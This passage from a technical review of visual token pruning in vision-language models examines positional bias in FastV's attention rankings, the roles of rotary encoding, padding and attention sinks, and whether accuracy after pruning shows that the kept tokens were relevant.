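VisPruner preserved 99.6 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's full performance over ten benchmarks with 128 tokens left, 96.6 per cent with 64 and 91.5 per cent with 32. The same comparison lists FastV at 85.4, 75.9 and 64.1 per cent, but these figures look too low. FastV's POPE score with 64 tokens is 48.0 in that comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues' own timing runs give 57.3 with 58 tokens, and Wen and colleagues measured 58.6 with 64. FastV's tokens may have been counted differently in the two sets of figures. VisPruner's lead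 on POPE is still large, as it scored 75.9 with 58 tokens in the timing runs.

Both the encoder's attention and the diverse tokens contribute to VisPruner's results. With 64 tokens left, adding the diverse tokens improved TextVQA by a further 2.3 per cent and POPE by a further 3.6 per cent. On POPE, the diverse tokens helped more than the encoder's attention did.

Wen and colleagues tested something similar inside FastV. They scored each image token by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from the last token and its "uniqueness", which they derived from its cosine similarity to the last token. With 144 image tokens left, the POPE score rose from 71.8 with attention alone to 82.8 with uniqueness alone. TextVQA scored 53.6 with either measure alone and 54.8 when attention had a weight of 0.2. ScienceQA hardly changed, and its best score was 65.7, when attention had a weight of 0.9.

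They conclude that perception tasks favour uniqueness and knowledge tasks favour attention. They count TextVQA as a knowledge task, although its best score came with a low weight on attention. Their measure of uniqueness is also odd because it compares each patch with the last token rather than with the other patches, so two hundred patches of the same sky could all score high. The POPE result shows that last-token attention is easy to beat on that benchmark, but it provides little evidence about diversity.

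The rival signals seem to have a smaller advantage in newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 88.9 per cent of the tokens pruned, Li and colleagues list FastV at 83.6 per cent of full performance, DivPrune (which selects for diversity) at 84.1, and VisionZip (which relies mainly on the encoder's attention) at 87.7. They re-ran DivPrune and VisionZip themselves but apparently not FastV, so the half-point difference between FastV and DivPrune is not meaningful. FastV trails by at most 4.1 points here, compared with 20 or more in Zhang and colleagues' table.

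### What a selection loses by ignoring the question

The obvious objection to these alternatives is that they keep the same tokens whatever the user asks. In a photograph of a bus in front of a small shop sign, the encoder's attention will probably fall mostly on the bus. Diversity selection may add a few patches of the sign, enough to show that there is a sign but perhaps too few to read it, even when the user asks what it says.

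Let $r_i(q)$ be how much the answer to question $q$ depends on image token $i$. A selection method that ignores the question can at best rank tokens by the average of $r_i(q)$ over the questions people ask. Last-token attention could in principle estimate $r_i(q)$ itself, but with errors. If those errors are larger than the differences in $r_i(q)$ between questions, ranking by the average selects better tokens.

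The success of VisPruner therefore depends on the benchmark questions as well as on the signals. If most of the questions concern the main objects in the picture, $r_i(q)$ hardly varies with $q$, so the text can add little. The results support the claim that last-token attention at layer 2 or 3 is noisy, but they do not show that the question is useless for choosing tokens.

Some results suggest that text-to-image attention is useful. Unrotated attention at layer 8 beat the grid on TextVQA and on the cluttered scenes of OCID-Ref, and FastV did slightly better with the text than without it in the Visual Haystack test. Yang and colleagues' text-guided method pulled ahead of two methods that ignore the question when all three pruned at layer 10.

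Li and colleagues first select tokens with the vision encoder and by diversity, then prune the rest in stages by the average attention from the text. Without the text-guided stage, MME fell from 1,754 to 1,690 and MMBench from 61.6 to 59.4. Without the encoder stage, the scores fell much further, to 1,589 and 51.4. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the reduced versions kept the same number of tokens, so the sizes of these drops are only a rough guide. But the drops fit the idea that attention from the text works better as a second filter than as the only one.

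### Biases in the encoder's own attention

The vision encoder's attention has spatial preferences too, including one for the centre of the image in the layer that VisPruner uses. A test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much such a preference could help. They divided the image sequence into quarters, each a horizontal band of six rows, kept only one band at a time, and averaged the results over GQA, TextVQA, POPE and MME. When they pruned in shallow layers, the middle bands gave the best accuracy, ahead of the bottom band, which receives the most attention from the text. The difference shrank after about the tenth layer.

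A ranking that preferred the centre would therefore do fairly well on these benchmarks. Some of the success of the encoder's attention could come from that preference and some from finding the objects in each picture, and comparisons with random selection cannot separate the two. Ranking by distance from the centre alone would be a better baseline, and would also show whether the encoder's attention does worse than an even grid on objects near the edges.

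A more serious problem is that the encoder's attention sometimes peaks on patches of empty background. Li and colleagues traced this to tokens with unusually large feature vectors. In their sample, most image tokens had a norm (vector length) below 60, but about 1 per cent had norms between 60 and 250. These outliers typically came from uniform areas such as sky and walls, where their patches closely resembled the surrounding ones. Their feature vectors were also very similar to each other. Yet they consistently received the most attention from the summary token, which makes them attention sinks.

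One per cent of 576 tokens is about six, which is almost a tenth of a budget of 64 and almost a fifth of a budget of 32. When Li and colleagues filtered out the outliers before VisionZip selected tokens, its MMBench score rose from 92.9 to 94.9 per cent of the full model's with 64 tokens, and from 89.2 to 91.8 per cent with 32. Across MMBench and POPE, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.6 points.

The sinks also weaken the argument from dispersion. Zhang and colleagues take concentrated attention as a sign that the encoder identifies important tokens with certainty, but some of it falls on patches of sky. Their own illustrations include such spots, which they describe as artefacts that encode global information about the image. A ranking can therefore be wrong even when entropy is low, although high entropy can still make one hard to trust.

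Removing these tokens could still hurt performance if they do hold global information. In Li and colleagues' method, averaging the outliers into a single token worked slightly better than deleting them, scoring 1,754 against 1,737 on MME and 61.6 against 60.2 on MMBench. A token that fails the location test of relevance, such as one from a blank wall that is irrelevant to the question, may therefore still pass the removal test by helping the model answer.

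A large norm is also an imperfect sign that a patch is useless. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B with 320 tokens left, Li and colleagues' method beat VisPruner on GQA and POPE but scored 54.6 on TextVQA, against VisPruner's 57.6. They suggest that patches containing small text can also have large norms, in which case the filter merges some of that text with the background.

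## Whether rotary position encoding causes the bias

The corrections for positional bias assume different causes. Endo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Pathak and Han attribute the bias to distance decay in rotary position encoding. Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to tendencies that language models learn from text.

These accounts can both be partly right. A model could learn during training to give more attention to recent tokens, and use the rotation to identify them. Removing the rotation would then flatten the attention, even though rotary encoding doesn't favour nearby tokens by itself. So even if the bias disappears without the rotation, that doesn't show that the rotation inherently produces it.

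### Distance decay in the ideal case

Under rotary encoding, the score between a text token and an image token is a sum of cosines, one for each pair of numbers in the query and key. The argument for distance decay starts from an ideal case in which the query and key are identical and every pair has the same length. The angle $\phi_j$ is then zero for every pair, and the score at distance $r$ is proportional to the mean cosine

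$$C(r) = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(r\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j = B^{-2j/d}$$

With $d = 128$ dimensions and the usual base $B = 10{,}000$, there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. At distance zero, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs take on different positive and negative values and roughly cancel, while those of the slow pairs stay close to 1.

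Replacing the sum with an integral shows the shape of the decay:

$$C(r) \approx \int_0^1 \cos(rB^{-u})\,du = \frac{1}{\ln B}\int_{r/B}^{r}\frac{\cos t}{t}\,dt \approx 1 - \frac{\ln r + 0.577}{\ln B}$$

The integral is about 0.56 at distance 30 and 0.24 at distance 600. Each doubling of the distance takes off about 0.075. (The actual sum of 64 cosines wobbles around this smooth curve, by roughly 0.05 at a distance of 600.)

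If $s$ is the score at distance zero, attention is proportional to $e^{sC(r)}$, which is a power of the distance, $r^{-s/\ln B}$. In the worked example with 40 text tokens, the bottom-right patch is 40 positions from the last text token and the top-left patch is 615 away. An $s$ of about 3 would give the bottom-right patch 2.5 times as much attention as the top-left, which is the ratio in Zhao and colleagues' curve for FastV on VQAv2. Decay of this kind could therefore produce a tilt of the observed size without extreme assumptions.

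The ideal case also implies that a longer question should reduce the bias. With 200 text tokens instead of 40, the two distances become 200 and 775, and the same $s$ gives a ratio of only 1.6.

### Why trained queries and keys need not decay

Real queries and keys are not identical. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue that decay with distance is unlikely to be the main reason rotary encoding works, and they prove that this decay doesn't have to occur.

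Their first result is that for any query and any distance $r_0$, some key gets the most attention at that distance. Setting $\phi_j = -r_0\theta_j$ in every pair turns each cosine into $\cos((r - r_0)\theta_j)$, so all of them reach 1 at $r = r_0$. A model that learned such keys could give more attention to the top of the picture as easily as to the bottom.

They also show that if queries and keys are independent random vectors with normally distributed entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. Queries and keys in a trained model are far from independent, so their scores may still decay with distance. But the result shows that scores decay in the ideal case because the query and key start out matched and the rotation reduces that match. If a query and key start out mismatched, their score can rise with distance.

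Pathak and Han argue from the score formula that the rotation inherently penalises distance, but the formula contains no such penalty without an assumption about the angles $\phi_j$. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful argument from the inventors of rotary encoding, which gives an upper limit on the size of the score and shows that this limit tends to shrink with distance. However, a score can stay well below its limit at every distance, in which case the limit barely constrains how the score changes. And if the score is negative, shrinking towards zero means *more* attention.

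How a trained model uses rotary encoding therefore has to be measured. Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, a text-only model from Google. They measured the average length of each rotated pair of dimensions in the queries and keys, because a pair that is short in either one can contribute little to the attention score. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs were much longer than the rest. A few heads relied on the fastest-rotating pairs instead, and some of these attended almost entirely to the current or previous token. For the last text token, a head like that attends to the neighbouring text, so its scores don't help to choose which image tokens to keep.

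The slowest pairs can't easily produce a steady slope in the score across an image. In LLaVA-1.5, the slowest pair turns by less than 4 degrees over the 575 steps from the first image token to the last. Fast pairs go round many times and produce ripples. The pairs best placed to produce a slope are those that turn by between about 29 and 180 degrees over the image, and only about a dozen of the 64 do. Whether the score rises or falls towards the bottom of the image depends heavily on the lengths and angles that training gave those pairs.

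The change in the bias with depth also suggests that training contributes to it. The rotation uses the same angles $\theta_j$ in every layer, yet the bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B weakens after the tenth layer. Something that differs between layers must therefore control the strength of the decay, and the learned queries and keys are the obvious candidate.

### Changing the position numbers

The most direct way to test the role of the rotation is to change the position numbers and look at the attention. Zhang and colleagues gave every image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B the same position, and they report that the positional bias disappeared and accuracy improved.

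If removing the rotation at the pruning layer removes most of the bias, then that rotation causes most of it, because any positional information already stored in the image tokens, for instance through the causal mask, would have survived the change. The figures that accompany the claim show how evenly the attention is spread and how accurate the pruned model is, but not where in the picture the attention now falls. A plot of attention against position would be much stronger evidence.

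Wang, Ni and colleagues compared two ways of numbering the image tokens that remain after pruning. The tokens can keep their original position numbers or be numbered consecutively, which closes the gaps and brings them nearer to the text. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 TextVQA examples, with 64 image tokens left. CDPruner chose these tokens before the language model ran, so the choice did not depend on the numbering. With consecutive numbers, the image tokens received more total attention from the text tokens in most layers.

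The pictures, questions and kept tokens were the same, so this is good evidence that distance affects attention in the trained model, and in the direction that decay predicts. But the measurement adds up the attention over all 64 tokens, so it doesn't show that attention rises from the top of the picture to the bottom. Renumbering also moves the system prompt closer to the text and changes the computation in every layer, and either could affect the total.

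Renumbering the tokens makes the model much worse at locating things, because it uses the original numbers to work out where they are. When another method, OTPrune, pruned 77.8 per cent of the tokens, numbering the rest consecutively raised the MME score from 1,325 to 1,370 but cut accuracy on one split of RefCOCO from 30.4 to 3.9. Shuffling the position numbers in Endo and colleagues' unpruned model also lowered the localisation average from 53.2 to 8.0.

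Wang, Ni and colleagues then restored the original position numbers in one layer at a time. Restoring any single layer from about layer 7 to layer 21 raised localisation accuracy substantially, and restoring layer 7 raised it to more than five times its previous level. Restoring a later layer made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to need position numbers to locate objects only after layers 2 and 3, where FastV usually prunes. The tilt in the early layers may contribute little to localisation, which would make it safer to remove from a ranking.

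### The failed replication

Endo and colleagues based their conclusion that rotary position encoding causes the bias mostly on the gains in accuracy when they left the rotation out of the ranking score. In example pictures in their supplement, the tokens kept without the rotation no longer gather at the bottom. Endo and colleagues report an average position of 80.7 per cent for the tokens kept with the rotation, but give no average for those kept without it.

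Zhao and colleagues repeated the change with FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 image tokens. The average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. Four scores rose and six fell, with the largest losses on MMBench (63.7 to 59.6), its Chinese version (56.6 to 50.9) and MME (1,442 to 1,330).

Their ten benchmarks include no localisation tasks, where Endo and colleagues found the largest gains. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies share five benchmarks. The table gives the score with the rotation, then without it.

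| Benchmark | Endo and colleagues, K = 3 | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.7 / 76.0 | 73.2 / 69.7 |
| GQA | 58.4 / 61.2 | 55.8 / 54.2 |
| VizWiz | 56.3 / 57.3 | 51.4 / 51.2 |
| TextVQA | 31.8 / 41.6 | 56.9 / 57.9 |
| POPE | 83.2 / 85.2 | 72.0 / 73.9 |

The gain on POPE is almost the same in both studies, but the results on VQAv2 and GQA move in opposite directions. TextVQA is hard to compare because Endo and colleagues removed the machine-read text that earlier studies had put in the prompt. If Zhao and colleagues left it in, the model could have answered many of the questions without using the writing in the image, and the choice of image tokens would have mattered less.

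The models differ too. The image encoder may matter little, since Endo and colleagues' gain in localisation stayed almost the same when they added DINOv2. But the bias arises in the language model, and both of their set-ups use Llama 2, while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations.

A conflict within LLaVA-1.5-7B is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues gave the image tokens a common position and every score rose, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed the rotation and most scores fell. Both changes give identical keys identical scores, but they produce different rankings. For a query $q$ and the key $k_n$ of image token $n$, the scores are

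$$\text{common position: } q^\top R_{-r}\,k_n, \qquad \text{no rotation: } q^\top k_n$$

where $r$ is the distance from the last text token to the common position. The fixed rotation $R_{-r}$ doesn't depend on $n$, so it introduces no preference for early or late tokens, but it does change how well each key matches the query. At a distance of 300, the fastest pair points about three-quarters of a turn away from where it would point at distance zero. A head that learned to match text with image content at distances of a few hundred tokens could match it badly at distance zero. This might be the unintended effect on attention that Endo and colleagues warn about.

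Running both versions in the same code would be an easy way to check this. Using the same code matters because the published FastV baselines disagree. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens and the same ten benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues list an average of 52.9 for ordinary FastV, while Zhao and colleagues list 59.6. This gap of 6.7 points is more than five times the drop that Zhao and colleagues attribute to removing the rotation.

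Even with a perfect replication, accuracy would only indirectly test whether the rotation causes the bias. Removing the rotation can flatten the positional trend but also damage the part of the score that reflects content. Accuracy would then fall even if the rotation had caused all of the bias. Accuracy could also rise because the new ranking finds more useful tokens, even if some of the positional trend remains.

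Zhao and colleagues' slope, $\sigma$, would be a more direct test of whether the rotation causes the bias. If removing the rotation reduced FastV's attention slope on VQAv2 from 0.91 to about zero, the rotation would be the cause, regardless of how the answers changed. They report slopes for FastV before and after their own correction, but only benchmark scores for the version without rotation.

### Padding tokens as attention sinks

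Some of the apparent preference for the bottom of the image is attention to blank border. In LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels fills 18 of the 24 rows of patches, leaving three blank rows above it and three below. These blank rows produce 144 tokens, more than the budget of 128 in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Zhao and colleagues found that padding tokens have abnormally large values in certain dimensions of their hidden states and also get high attention scores. To measure how much this matters, they tested the positional correction and padding removal separately. The scores are averages over only three benchmarks (VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA), so FastV's starting score is higher than its ten-benchmark average.

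| Correction | FastV | PyramidDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Position only | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Padding only | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| Both | 64.6 | 64.0 |

Removing padding helps slightly more than correcting for position. The gains from the two corrections mostly overlap, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as complementary. For FastV, the corrections gain 2.0 and 2.2 points separately and 2.6 together. This makes sense if both corrections discard many of the same tokens. In a landscape picture, the blank strip at the bottom is late in the sequence and empty, so either correction lowers its rank.

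However, padding can't be the whole cause of the bias. FastV also keeps more tokens from the lower regions of square images, which need no padding. In a landscape image, the padding strips above and below are the same size, so they would get equal attention if padding drew attention regardless of its position. The lower strip gets more, so something else must also be involved.

That interaction might help explain the failed replication. With the rotation, distance may lower the scores of the upper strip. Without it, padding tokens from both strips could have an equal chance of being kept, and the model might keep more blank border. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that removes both the rotation and the padding. If accuracy rose in that test, padding would be a good explanation for the losses.

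Zhao and colleagues filled the border with the average colour, another constant value, random noise or a mirror image of the picture, and FastV's average barely changed, staying between 62.0 and 62.3. The attention sinks stayed in the border with the first three fillings but moved to background areas of the picture with the mirror image. The sinks therefore don't seem to need a blank border, and a model trained without padding could still have them.

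### The causal mask pulls towards early tokens

The causal mask also causes position effects, even without any position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the mask increasingly favours *early* tokens as a network gets deeper.

Take three tokens, each of which spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each. But the second token has also taken half of its information from the first, so after two layers the third token draws 61 per cent from the first token, and after three layers 79 per cent. Wu and colleagues write the share of token $i$'s information that comes from token $j$ as an entry in a product of attention matrices:

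$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \big(A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}$$

In a model that contains only attention, the first token's share provably tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. Real language models also have residual connections, which let each token keep its own content from layer to layer, so the effect in practice is probably weaker.

This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in pruning and concerns a different quantity. FastV ranks image tokens by the attention they receive in a single layer, whereas $P^{(t)}$ measures where information came from, traced back through many layers. A late image token can receive a lot of direct attention while most of its content comes from patches higher up in the image.

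Wu and colleagues also analysed how the mask interacts with distance decay. For a simpler encoding than the rotary one, which subtracts a fixed penalty $m$ from the score for every token of distance, the greatest cumulative influence comes from tokens at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With $m = 0.1$, this distance is 19 tokens at a depth of 2 and 285 tokens at a depth of 30. Decay dominates in shallow networks, and the mask gradually shifts the influence towards earlier tokens as depth increases. The analysis of rotary encoding gives the same pattern, but it assumes that the model uses only its slowest pairs and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned. The theory doesn't predict that the bias fades in deeper layers, because it concerns cumulative influence and not the attention scores at any one layer.

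The mask might still favour late image tokens indirectly. They can draw on more of the picture, so their keys may match more questions. This would tilt the scores towards the bottom of the picture even if all image tokens had the same position number. But Zhang and colleagues report that the bias vanishes when all image tokens share a position number, which counts against a large effect of this kind, at least at the layer where they prune.

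### Habits learned from text

Zhao and colleagues believe that the preference for recent tokens comes from training to predict the next token, and that changing the position encoding alone cannot fully remove it. This is plausible, since the words most useful for predicting the next one are often nearby. As support, they cite earlier work on language models and the failed replication, but the failed replication is weak evidence because accuracy could have fallen for other reasons.

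Wu and colleagues separated the effects of training data and architecture in a controlled experiment. They trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label. The network had to give the label of a final item that matched one of the eight. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks did better with early items, and rotary encoding reduced this preference. When the matching item was always either first or last, two-layer networks with rotary encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with the causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

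In these networks, the training data determined which positions the model favoured, and the position encoding made it possible to favour the end. If language models learn a preference for recent tokens in the same way, Zhao and colleagues could be right about the origin of the bias while Endo and colleagues are right that removing the rotation eliminates it. The networks are tiny and were never given images, so this is only a possible explanation for the bias in LLaVA.

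Differences between vision-language models fit this combined account better than inherent decay. *D2Pruner* found that InternVL, which also uses rotary encoding, favours all the edges of the picture, but distance decay does not explain why it would favour the top edge.

Qwen2-VL and its successors use a two-dimensional form of rotary encoding that gives each image token a row number and a column number. The text after the image continues from the largest of these numbers. With 24 rows and 40 text tokens, the last text token is 40 steps from the bottom row and 63 from the top row. In the ideal case above, with the same $s$, the bottom row would get at most 1.16 times as much attention as the top row, whereas the ratio between the corners is about 2.5 under ordinary numbering. The right-hand side would have the same small advantage over the left.

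Two-dimensional encoding should therefore nearly remove a bias that comes from distance decay. *D2Pruner* reports that QwenVL, too, favours all the edges. If the model used two-dimensional encoding, distance decay predicts the lack of a tilt towards the bottom but not the preference for the top and left edges, which might come from attention sinks or something learned in training.

In *Where and How to Prune*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied screenshots with Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They argue from the rotary formula that keeping tokens from only one area during pruning makes it harder for the model to infer where those tokens belong in the whole image. This is a consequence of clustering, so it isn't evidence about what causes the clustering.

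### What would separate the explanations

Several simple changes to the input would help distinguish the explanations, because they predict different results. The table shows where the kept tokens should cluster in a model like LLaVA-1.5 if each explanation were the only cause. The causal mask column assumes that late tokens attract attention because they have gathered more information.

| Change | Rotation | Causal mask | Picture content |
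|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the picture upside down | Bottom | Bottom | Top |
| Feed in the patches in reverse order | Top | Top | Bottom |
| Reverse only the position numbers | Top | Bottom | Bottom |
| Put 160 neutral words after the image | Bottom, but less strongly | Bottom | Bottom |

Flipping the image or reversing the scan order separates the effect of position from that of content, but not the effect of the rotary encoding from that of the causal mask. Reversing only the position numbers separates these two, because each patch keeps its place in the sequence and can still attend to the same patches. Endo and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling the position numbers, but they measured only accuracy. Plotting the last token's attention against both the shuffled numbers and the true order would show which one the attention follows.

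Putting the question before the image would be a limited test of whether decay causes the bias. A few template tokens would still follow the image, and the last of them would still be nearest to the bottom row. Decay predicts a steeper tilt because that distance would be shorter. But the image tokens could then attend to the question, so their content would change along with the distances.

None of these tests would show whether the decay is inherent in the rotation or learned. To find out, one could average the unrotated queries of the last text token and the unrotated keys of the image tokens over many pictures, then compute the score $\bar{q}^\top R_{-r}\,\bar{k}$ at each distance $r$. Doing this for each head in layers 2 and 3 would show how much of the tilt the rotation produces from average content alone, and which of the 64 pairs are responsible. Repeating it on the language model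 before its training on images would show whether the preference came from training on text.

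## Whether accuracy after pruning shows that the kept tokens were relevant

Much of the evidence about attention rankings depends on inferring relevance from accuracy. A method discards most of the image tokens, the model still answers nearly as many questions correctly, and the researchers conclude that the kept tokens were the relevant ones.

The result shows only that the kept tokens were enough for those questions. Many other sets of tokens might have been enough too. If an answer depends on 10 of the 144 tokens that FastV keeps, we can't tell from the accuracy score which 10, or whether the other 134 were better choices than the tokens it discards.

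### Losses by task

Endo and colleagues used FastV's ranking to prune 75 per cent of the image tokens after layer 3. The loss is a percentage of the unpruned score.

| Benchmark | Task | No pruning | Pruned | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | Spatial relations | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5 |
| TallyQA | Counting | 59.3 | 57.1 | 3.7 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8 |
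| VizWiz | People's own photographs | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1 |
| GQA | Objects and their relations | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7 |
| VQAv2 | Open questions | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9 |
| TextVQA | Writing in pictures | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0 |
| OCID-Ref | Localisation in clutter | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0 |
| RefCOCO | Localisation | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9 |
| RefCOCO+ | Localisation | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9 |
| RefCOCOg | Localisation | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0 |

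FastV uses the same ranking rule in every row, and its bias towards the bottom of the image is not specific to localisation. The first seven rows therefore do not show that FastV keeps the right tokens, although they would appear to if read alone.

The percentages also make some losses look smaller than they are. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50. The unpruned model scores 37.4 points more than that, and pruning lowers its score by 4.2 points. This loss is 11 per cent of the model's margin over guessing, but only 4.8 per cent of its total score.

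A simple model shows why a small loss is so hard to interpret. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the model's correct answers depend on detail in one particular part of the picture, and that the selection keeps that part in a share $c$ of those cases. If all other answers survive pruning, then

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after pruning}}{\text{accuracy before}} = 1 - \lambda(1-c)$$

For GQA, $\lambda(1-c)$ is 0.077. That could mean an excellent selection on a demanding benchmark ($c = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.77$) or a poor selection on an easy one ($c = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.10$). The score alone can't separate these cases. For RefCOCO, $\lambda(1-c)$ is 0.889, and since $\lambda$ can't be more than 1, $c$ can be at most 0.11. A large loss therefore tells us much more about the selection than a small one, provided that a wrong answer means the necessary tokens were missing. (That proviso turns out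 to matter.)

The losses at other pruning ratios fit this reading. Localisation accuracy fell roughly linearly to zero as the ratio rose, and discarding half of the tokens reduced it by 45 per cent. If the ranking had put the described object's tokens first, accuracy should have stayed fairly flat until too few tokens were kept to cover the object. A linear decline is closer to what we would expect if pruning removed the picture strip by strip, regardless of the description.

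A model can score well on some benchmarks with little information about where things are. When Endo and colleagues shuffled the position numbers of the image tokens in the unpruned model, localisation was ruined, but the GQA score fell only from 63.3 to 60.3 and the VSR score from 63.3 to 59.2. The small drop on VSR is odd because VSR tests spatial relations. The vision encoder may have left some information about location in the tokens themselves, but evidently not enough for the model to draw a box around an object.

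### Removing the same tokens before the language model

The accuracy losses might be small because tokens from the top of the image pass their information to later tokens during the first three layers, before pruning discards them. Or the questions might not need that information.

Endo and colleagues separated these explanations by running the model in three ways:

1. Prune after layer 3 as usual, and record which image tokens survive.
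2. Run the model again with only those tokens, removing the others before they reach the language model.
3. Run it with no image tokens at all.

The second run did about as well as the first on every task. The third did substantially worse on every benchmark except VizWiz and AI2D.

On VizWiz and AI2D, accuracy after pruning is almost no evidence that the kept tokens were relevant, because the model does nearly as well without any image tokens. The other benchmarks require the image, but on many of them the model does nearly as well with a badly chosen quarter of it. Endo and colleagues conclude that comparing a model's accuracy with and without the image is not enough to show whether a benchmark tests detailed vision. That seems right, because a model may need only a strip of sand along the bottom of a photograph to identify a beach. It would then fail without the image, even though the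 task doesn't require detailed vision.

The experiment rules out information passing between tokens in the first three layers of the language model as the main reason accuracy survives pruning. But tokens may already have exchanged information in the vision encoder, and removing the top tokens before the language model doesn't undo that exchange.

One could test whether the kept tokens also carry information about the discarded patches by blacking out those patches in the picture and encoding it again. If accuracy then fell, the kept tokens probably did carry such information. But large black areas are unusual input for the encoder and could lower accuracy on their own.

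The experiment also doesn't rule out that the kept tokens were relevant by chance. If most VQAv2 questions happened to concern the lower part of the photograph, ranking tokens by row number would work well on them. The answers would depend on the kept tokens, so those tokens would be relevant by the removal test, but this wouldn't be evidence that attention scores can identify relevant tokens.

### Keeping one band of the picture

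Zhang and colleagues kept one horizontal band, a quarter of the image, at a time. In shallow layers, the middle bands gave the best accuracy, although the bottom band receives the most attention from the text. A large region that receives more attention therefore doesn't necessarily contain more useful tokens. Attention could still rank the tokens sensibly within each band, which this test doesn't measure.

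The middle bands' lead shrinks beyond about layer 10, and Zhang and colleagues connect this to the weakening of the positional bias. But they fixed the bands in advance, so changes in how the text's attention ranks the image tokens can't affect which ones are pruned.

It seems more likely that the model has already gathered the necessary information from all four bands by layer 10, in which case it matters less which band remains. This explanation is compatible with the results of removing tokens before the language model, because Endo and colleagues chose those tokens using a ranking at layer 3.

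### Different selections with similar scores

If high accuracy after pruning showed that the kept tokens were relevant, two methods with the same accuracy should keep roughly the same tokens. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham et al., 2026) tests this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by comparing selection based on the attention of the vision encoder's summary token with selection of tokens that differ from each other and fit the instruction. Neither method uses text-to-image attention, so the study doesn't test FastV's ranking directly, but the problem it raises applies to any ranking.

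Overlap is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The table lists accuracy for attention first, then for diversity.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Overlap | Accuracy, 64 tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.8 / 52.6 | 0.39 | 52.1 / 51.7 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 76.2 / 76.6 | 0.34 | 73.2 / 75.4 | 0.20 |
| MMBench | 62.5 / 63.1 | 0.39 | 61.3 / 61.2 | 0.22 |
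| GQA | 58.5 / 59.8 | 0.30 | 55.6 / 58.7 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.30 to 0.39 means that the two selections share roughly 59 to 72 of their 128 tokens, compared with about 28 for two random selections. With 64 tokens, they share roughly 20 to 26, compared with 7 by chance. Song and colleagues call the sets largely disjoint, which slightly overstates the difference at 128 tokens.

The roughly 60 tokens that both selections of 128 share might account for much of the accuracy of each, since pruning by attention still scores 73.2 on VQAv2 with only 64 tokens. Running the model once with only the shared tokens and once with only the unshared ones would test this.

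The individual answers provide better evidence. Song and colleagues compared two versions of their method on GQA with 64 tokens. The version using only diversity answered 58.7 per cent of questions correctly, and the version using only attention answered 56.0 per cent correctly. Only the diversity version was right on 8.1 per cent of the questions, and only the attention version was right on 5.3 per cent, so they differed in correctness on 13.4 per cent. Two attention-only runs with slightly different settings differed on 2.4 per cent.

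Not all of that disagreement reflects what the tokens showed. Mild blur, noise and similar changes to the image switched 4.3 to 5.6 per cent of the unpruned model's answers between right and wrong. At least one of the two pruned versions was right on about 64 per cent of the questions, compared with 61.9 per cent for the unpruned model. The pruned versions must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the unpruned model got wrong, either through luck or because pruning removed something distracting.

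Even so, the two selections seem to preserve different useful information, which the similar averages don't show. Either selection was enough to answer some questions, but for others, one lacked information that the other had. Average accuracy can't identify a single relevant set of tokens, and many questions may have no such set.

The averages are also only roughly similar. On GQA, which has 12,578 test questions, the diversity version scored 2.7 points higher, a gap of about eight standard errors and too large to be explained by chance.

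Discarding the highest-ranked tokens tests more directly whether they matter. Song and colleagues did this on GQA, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9 with all 576 image tokens.

| Tokens left | Most-attended tokens removed | Random tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| 448 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| 320 | 54.1 | 60.6 |
| 192 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| 64 | 38.7 | 55.2 |

Removing the 128 most-attended tokens lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for 128 random tokens. This is decent evidence that the encoder's attention is high on tokens that the answers depend on. Wen and colleagues' reversed ranking provided similar evidence for attention from the text.

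The two columns differ in more than attention, because the encoder's attention tends to favour particular regions. Removing the tokens it ranks highest may leave a hole in the image, while random removal thins out every object evenly. Removing 128 neighbouring tokens that receive little attention would show how much of the 3.4 points comes from removing adjacent tokens.

### Why the weight does not measure the effect

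Attention weights and removal can disagree for a simple mathematical reason. Recall that deleting a token with weight $a$ and value vector $v$ changes an attention head's output from $o$ to $o'$, where

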